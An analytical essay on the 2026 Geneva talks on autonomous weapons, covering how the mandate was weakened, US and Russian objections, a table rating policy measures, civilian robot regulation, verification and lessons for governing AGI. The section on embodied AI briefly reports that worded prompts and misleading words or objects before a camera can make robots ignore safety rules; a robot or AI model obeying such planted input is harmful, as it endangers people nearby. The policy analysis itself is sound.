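Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama and many other governments wanted the 2026 review conference to start treaty negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. That number overstates support for a treaty, since a country can vote for a resolution without wanting binding rules. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its members.

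The proposal became weaker as the conference went on, as *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies report the same result.

| When | What the text would have governments do |
|---|---|
| Early October | Negotiate for 25 days and submit a draft protocol in 2027 |
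| 23 October | Negotiate for 15 days in each of two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out how existing law applies |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Members adopted the last version. According to Jurist, it calls for the expert group to work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the text should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Russia had reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

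ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", and the campaigner Beatrice Fihn describing it as "pushing the can down the road". Both descriptions are defensible. The experts previously had to list elements of an instrument, and now they must write one by a set date. But any member can still block the result in 2028. Even if none does, binding rules might not apply before about 2031, since the protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force. If Ukraine keeps making 10 million drones a year, it will make 20 million more before the group's mandate ends.

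### What the United States and Russia object to

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia says that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence needs. The United States prefers voluntary standards, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI that more than 50 governments have endorsed. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that autonomy could protect civilians, for example by letting a munition disarm itself or identify its target more accurately.

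The point about existing law is partly right, since that law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. But it gives little guidance on how much an operator must know before launching a weapon that will choose its target an hour later. Supporters of a treaty want a shared answer. Voluntary standards could provide one, and governments could adopt them sooner but also drop them as soon as a war made them inconvenient.

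The argument that autonomy saves lives is also reasonable, but it is a better argument for regulation than for having no treaty. The ICRC's restrictions would allow a weapon that found tanks more accurately.

### Would each measure help now, later or both?

The Geneva talks cover only some of the proposed measures. Nobody has tested most of these measures on a large scale, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements.

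| Measure | Effect on present harm | Effect on long-run risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over strikes | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Small so far | Large for mass killing, small for accidental war |
| Limits on numbers | Potentially large, but armies at war would refuse | Large |
| Counter-drone defence | Large | Moderate |
| Legal constraints built into military AI | Moderate | Potentially large for coups |
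| Security standards for civilian robots | Small | Moderate |
| Monitoring of automated factories | None | Potentially large |

Requiring human control does less to reduce present harm than its popularity suggests, because people already pilot most of the drones that kill civilians. Its value against mass killing depends on how long each approval takes. If approving each of two million strikes took one minute, 1,000 operators would need about 33 hours. At one second each, 17 operators could approve them all in the same time. The rule would therefore force anyone planning a massacre to find many willing helpers only if each approval required real consideration rather than just a click.

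A ban on weapons that target people would prevent little harm today, since armies rarely use them. Their rare use may also make the ban easier to agree on, as it did for blinding lasers. The ban would do much less to prevent an accidental war, which could begin when machines attack other machines. The ban on unpredictable weapons would help more with that risk, but it would be hard to define because any system that learns from examples can behave unexpectedly.

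The number of weapons matters for mass killing and for the use of military machines in a coup, but the Geneva proposals concentrate on how each weapon behaves. Countries have agreed to limit the number of weapons before. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed each of the two Cold War alliances 20,000 tanks and let inspectors check. Russia withdrew from it in 2023. Drones are harder to limit because factories can make them quickly. A country that produced 10 million a year could have no stockpile and still build a million in about five weeks, so a useful limit would have to cover factories as well as weapons.

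Large automated factories are hard to hide, and they need steady supplies of chips, motors and electricity, so outsiders could estimate how many machines they made. It would be harder to tell what the machines were for. A plant that makes delivery drones can also make attack drones, and a government that wanted a robot army could describe its robots as warehouse workers. Monitoring might still give other countries a year or two of warning, which could be valuable if production were doubling every year.

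Drone defences do not require a treaty, and a town can benefit from them within weeks. They should also help against later swarms, but they would not protect people from a government that controlled both the swarms and the defences. Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, points out in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that very effective missile defences could upset the nuclear balance.

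Designers could build legal limits into military AI, such as a block on firing at marked hospitals. Going further is difficult, according to Aguirre, because a weapon that can disobey its commander might also disobey lawful orders, but one that always obeys removes the chance that a soldier will refuse to commit an atrocity. Simple, fixed limits avoid some of this problem because the machine doesn't have to interpret the law. The army that owns the weapon could still remove them, so someone outside the chain of command would need the power to check that they remain in place.

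### Robots that existing law misses

Many robots that could cause harm are not weapons. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about civilian machines that use AI to sense and act in the physical world. The researchers reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain, and found that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars leave out much of what newer robots can do.

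One gap is in safety testing. An inspector can test a welding arm and expect it to behave the same way next year, but a robot that keeps learning may behave differently after it has passed. Another is in responsibility for accidents. If a highly autonomous surgical robot removed a healthy organ, the patient might not know whether to sue the hospital, the manufacturer or the company that made the AI.

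Robots that take instructions in ordinary language can share a weakness with chatbots. Researchers have shown that carefully worded prompts can get robots to ignore their safety rules, and Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker might do the same by placing misleading words or objects in front of a robot's camera. The people who wrote rules for older robots assumed that a machine became dangerous because of a fault, rather than because someone had deliberately misled it.

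They recommend compulsory testing and certification, clearer liability, more safety research, and industry standards that can apply before legislatures act. These measures would mostly reduce accidents and small attacks. Testing robots one at a time would not be enough to prevent the long-run danger of mass hijacking, since a million certified robots could share a flaw. Standards would also have to limit how many robots one account or software update could control.

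Some machines could fall outside both civilian and military rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The CCW applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used armed robots against protesters might therefore violate neither the Act nor the CCW, though it could still violate human rights law.

### Practice for governing AGI?

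Aguirre argued in 2020 that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run" for governing AGI. Both problems involve secrecy, rivalry and machines whose behaviour people can't fully predict. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has written principles for AI, usually leave out military questions so that members can agree. Aguirre thought this avoided the issues that would matter most in a dangerous race for AGI, and that governments needed practice negotiating them.

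Aguirre also called these weapons the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate on AI. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and no strong interest group was pushing for them. The last point is no longer true, because armies in Ukraine and Russia now rely on drones and companies make a lot of money selling them.

If this was the easy case, the result in Geneva is a bad sign for rules on AGI. Governments agreed on a subject and a date, but not on whether to negotiate. They may even have learned the wrong lesson, since Russia now knows that it can hold up the talks with few consequences.

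There are reasons to be less pessimistic about an agreement on AGI. It could start with the two or three countries that have the most advanced AI, without the consent of 128. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached their non-binding 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons this way. The incentives also differ, because an autonomous weapon that works as intended threatens only the enemy, whereas a misaligned AGI would threaten the country that built it. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to accept limits.

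So the Geneva talks are weak evidence about AGI in either direction, but they are better evidence that seeking consensus among all military powers is too slow for technology that changes within months. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate elsewhere. A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind the armies that matter most, but it could settle definitions and discourage companies in other countries from selling the banned weapons.

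### Can anyone check the software?

Any treaty also has to deal with cheating. An inspector can count tanks, but a drone flown by a pilot may look exactly like one that chooses its own targets. The difference can be a piece of software, which an army could install after the inspectors left. Armies would also hesitate to show the code to a rival, who might learn how to fool the drones.

An army that meant to break a treaty it had signed would presumably encrypt the data on its drones, unlike whoever launched the Zaporizhzhia drone. It could also fit the drones with antennas they never used.

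If each weapon kept a log that its operators could not alter, an army could show who had approved a disputed strike and what that person had seen. This would help assign blame for civilian deaths, a present harm, but it would not reveal a secret force that had never fought. The army could also refuse to hand over the log.

Treaties don't always need inspectors. The blinding-laser protocol has none, and no army has since used such lasers widely, probably because they offer little advantage. Autonomy could give drones a large advantage when jamming cuts them off from their pilots, so armies would be much more tempted to violate a ban on autonomous drones.

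Compliance with rules might be easier to verify for AGI than for drones. Training the most advanced AI systems takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a program on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Governments would therefore learn little about inspecting data centres from inspecting drones. But once someone had trained a dangerous system, copies of it could run in many more places, and inspectors would again have to look for software.

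### Where the two aims conflict

A rule that makes autonomous weapons safer for civilians could also make them more acceptable. Aguirre observes that the United States has been willing to strike targets in some other countries, and expects it to hesitate even less if its weapons kill fewer bystanders. A protocol could also make approved weapons more acceptable by giving them a respectable legal status. An army that had bought a few thousand drones with doubtful software might buy millions once the drones met an international standard.

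It would be better to combine rules on accuracy with limits on scale, such as the number of weapons one person may launch, than to keep weapons inaccurate to discourage their use. Deliberately keeping them inaccurate would be perverse. The ICRC's restrictions on area and duration partly limit scale, but they apply to individual attacks and not to the size of an army's stockpile.

Defence creates a similar problem. The interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities from Shahed drones come from the same kinds of factory as attack drones, so a country that prepares well against swarms also gets better at building its own. Few people would tell Ukraine to stop for that reason. But if every country built such factories for self-defence, the world could end up with enough of them to make billions of drones.

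Security rules for civilian robots can also reduce one risk while creating another. A remote off switch would let a manufacturer stop a robot that was hurting someone, or a whole fleet that hackers had taken over. It would also give whoever controlled the switch power over every hospital, farm and warehouse that relied on those robots. Splitting control among several organisations would reduce that danger but make the switch slower to use in an emergency.
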